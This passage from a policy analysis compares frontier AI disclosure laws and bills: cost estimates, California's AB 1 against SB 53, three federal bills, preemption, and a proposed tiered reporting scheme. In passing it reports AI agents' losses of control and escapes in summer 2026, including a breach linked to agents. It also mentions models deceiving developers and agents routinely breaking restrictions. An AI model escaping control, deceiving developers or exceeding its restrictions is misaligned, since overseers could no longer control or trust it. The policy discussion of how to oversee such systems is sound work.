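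The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, used figures from the same study to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that this misused their numbers, partly by applying costs for high-risk systems to far too much of the AI industry. The dispute matters for frontier laws because it was about what companies would have done anyway. A developer that already publishes long system cards has little to add, but one that has never tested for biological risk has to build a testing programme, a cost that comes more from the testing than from the report.

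Outside assessment is likely to cost more than writing the disclosures. METR's assessment of one question at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Assuming a specialist costs $400,000 for a 46-week working year, that comes to about $235,000. Assessing four subjects twice a year would cost about $1.9 million, which is 1.9% of a $100 million research budget but 19% of a $10 million one. These figures exclude the company's own staff time, which could easily double them.

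Sarbanes-Oxley is a reason to treat any cost forecast with caution. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission expected the internal-control rule to cost an average company $91,000 a year, not counting the auditor's fee. In 2005 Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 mostly large companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The two figures cover different companies and different costs, but the auditors' work and the preparation for it account for much of the gap. A legislature that adds audits to a disclosure law should expect them to make up most of the cost of compliance.

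### AB 1: California's proposed second version

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. It would amend SB 53 to cover more companies and more of the development process (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The comparison below relies mainly on her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026). The lower compute threshold comes from *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the bill.

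| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations |
| Top tier | Annual revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 24 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Tell an authority within 24 hours | Tell an authority within one hour |
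| Risk assessment before internal use | Only as the company's framework provides | Required |
| Outside check | None required | Embedded evaluators, assigned by the state, for the top tier |
| Emergency powers | None | The Office of Emergency Services can issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it |

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would cover the efficient laboratory from the earlier comparison, whose 6 × 10^25 model rivals the leaders' but is not covered by SB 53. It would probably also cover many of the Claude models that Kaplan described as below 10^26. The new threshold would match the EU's, so a company could use one compute count for both laws.

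The two thresholds in AB 1 leave room for a middle tier. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A final training run of 10^25 operations then costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 costs about $139 million. A company could become a frontier developer with a $14 million run and stay far below the top tier. But a developer that trained a model above SB 53's threshold within a year would probably enter the top tier because of that run's cost alone. That includes the start-up with $80 million in revenue, which SB 53 allows to keep its dangerous biology result to itself.

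AB 1 widens the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like those of summer 2026, which matters more than the 24-hour deadline. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach within about two days of linking the breach to its agents, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference. A wider definition might have required a report on the earlier escapes, if staff had recognised them. One-hour and 24-hour reports will often contain errors, so companies need to be able to correct them without being punished for the first version.

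If the state assigned evaluators, a company could not choose or dismiss them, which would fix two weaknesses of the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. But the state would then have to find qualified people who don't depend on the industry. Bauer-Kahan's office says the bill also has stronger whistleblower protections than SB 53, and Mowshowitz says it treats recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors) as a catastrophic risk.

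Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of AB 1, and its sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta's department and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects legislators to fix technical problems first. The bill doesn't fully close the distillation gap, because a student model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations would still be below the threshold. But a company in the top tier would have to assess the internal teacher model before using it, and an evaluator could read the assessment.

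### California's November recommendations

AB 1 grew out of a report that Governor Newsom's administration published on 18 November. According to the Governor's summary, the report recommended wider incident reporting, transparency about automated AI research, and verified shutdown plans. It also recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. SB 27 takes up the limits on AI research.

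Of the report's recommendations, state safety standards for all AI companies would have the largest effect on disclosure. A company's documents would then show whether it was doing enough, as well as whether it had kept its own promises, and companies would no longer benefit from writing vague frameworks. AB 1 applies only to frontier developers, so applying the report's baseline to other AI companies would require a separate law.

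Newsom leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the Legislature on the recommendations from then on, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

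| Bill | What a developer would have to show | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan in November | That it has managed its risks, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Enough to win approval before it releases a model | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | That the model meets government standards, before internal or outside use | Government evaluators inside the company |

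The July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed disclosure rules, and some of them repair faults in SB 53. A company would have to report stolen parameters or a loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. If it redacted a published report, it would have to send the Commerce Department the full text so an official could check whether the redaction was justified. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, as in SB 53, but each day would count as a new violation.

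Its method for updating the thresholds is worse. The Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending figures but never lower them. That protects companies from an agency that wants to regulate everyone, but as algorithms improve, dangerous models will take less compute to build, so a compute threshold that can only rise will miss more of them each year.

Under the MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, companies disclose information as part of a licence application. They have a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions, since not answering would delay their product. The public would see the answers only if the law also required publication.

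The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, backed by civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its weakness is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after enactment. By then, at the two rates of efficiency gain compared earlier, a developer could match a given model with between a fifteenth and a half of the computing needed at enactment. The disclosure duties could start much sooner than the testing regime, since companies already write most of the documents.

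None of these bills is close to passing. Any bill still pending when the new Congress begins on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. Separately, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Would federal law replace state law?

The FRONTIER Act began as part of *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives. Its three-year override of state laws on model development could conflict with California's proposals on testing and controlling that development, as Newsweek notes. Bullock calls it the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws so broadly.

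The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows what the exchange would involve. The draft is stricter than the state laws in some respects, since it counts incidents that cause no harm and catastrophes that involve more than one event. But it leaves out models that deceive their developers, and it covers only companies with more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would have no duties under the draft, and its state might be unable to impose any.

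Obernolte and Trahan improved the disclosure rules when they turned the draft into a bill. They restored the deception category (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026) and cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). They also narrowed the override of state law. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, the July bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

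Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum, and the MONITOR and SAFE bills would also let stronger state laws stand. Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Companies would still face several sets of rules, which is the best argument for a federal override of state laws. If governments shared one report, companies would avoid much of the duplicate paperwork, and states could still ask for more. An override makes more sense for conflicts that shared reporting can't resolve, such as two states ordering incompatible safeguards for the same model.

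### One worked scheme

The illustrative scheme below combines parts of the laws and bills above. Its baseline tier covers every developer of a foundation model. The frontier tier starts at 10^25 operations, and a regulator could add a model that independent tests show to be equally capable. The top tier covers frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, and a company leaves it after two years of spending less than $80 million a year.

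| Tier | Trigger | Item | Audience | Deadline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Release | One-page safety statement: which severe risks the developer tested for, and what it found | Public | By release | Fines for false statements; occasional tests by the regulator |
| Frontier | A plan to train past 10^25 operations | Notice of the planned computing, corrected when training ends | Regulator | Two weeks after approving the plan | Cloud bills and hardware records |
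| Frontier | Release | Model report with test methods, results and safeguards | Regulator in full; public with redactions | By release | Regulator compares the two versions and asks for some raw results |
| Frontier | Loss of control, theft of parameters or serious deception, even without injury | Incident report | Regulator; other developers receive a technical warning | First notice in 24 hours; full account in 30 days | Reports from victims and whistleblowers |
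| Top | First use of a new model to build other models, then every quarter | Assessment of risks from internal use | Regulator and evaluators; public summary six months later | Before that use begins | State-assigned embedded evaluators |
| Top | Entering the tier, then every year | Safety framework and compliance audit | Public, with redactions | Framework in 90 days; first audit within a year | State-assigned auditor |

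Under this scheme, the market leader with a secret teacher model and a small public student model would have to assess the teacher before using it and publish a safety statement for the student. The start-up with the dangerous biology result would have to publish it but could withhold details that would help an attacker.

Each row is open to a serious objection:

- **Safety statement.** Many small developers will write that they tested for nothing. That is useful to a careful customer, but it also tells criminals which models to try first.
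- **Training notice.** The regulator may get prompt notice of large, harmless models and none of small, distilled ones that are dangerous.
- **Model report.** A company that crosses 10^25 with a $14 million training run may be unable to afford good biology tests. It would publish weak results, and readers might take them as reassurance.
- **Incident report.** Agents break minor restrictions all the time. If companies report every case to be safe, a small office could miss the one that matters.
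- **Internal-use assessment.** Companies retrain internal models continually, so they will dispute what counts as a new one. A strict reading could hold up routine work, and a loose one would let a company make large changes without a fresh assessment.
- **Framework and audit.** As in Illinois, a company with weak promises could get a clean report, unless the state also sets a standard for what the framework must contain.
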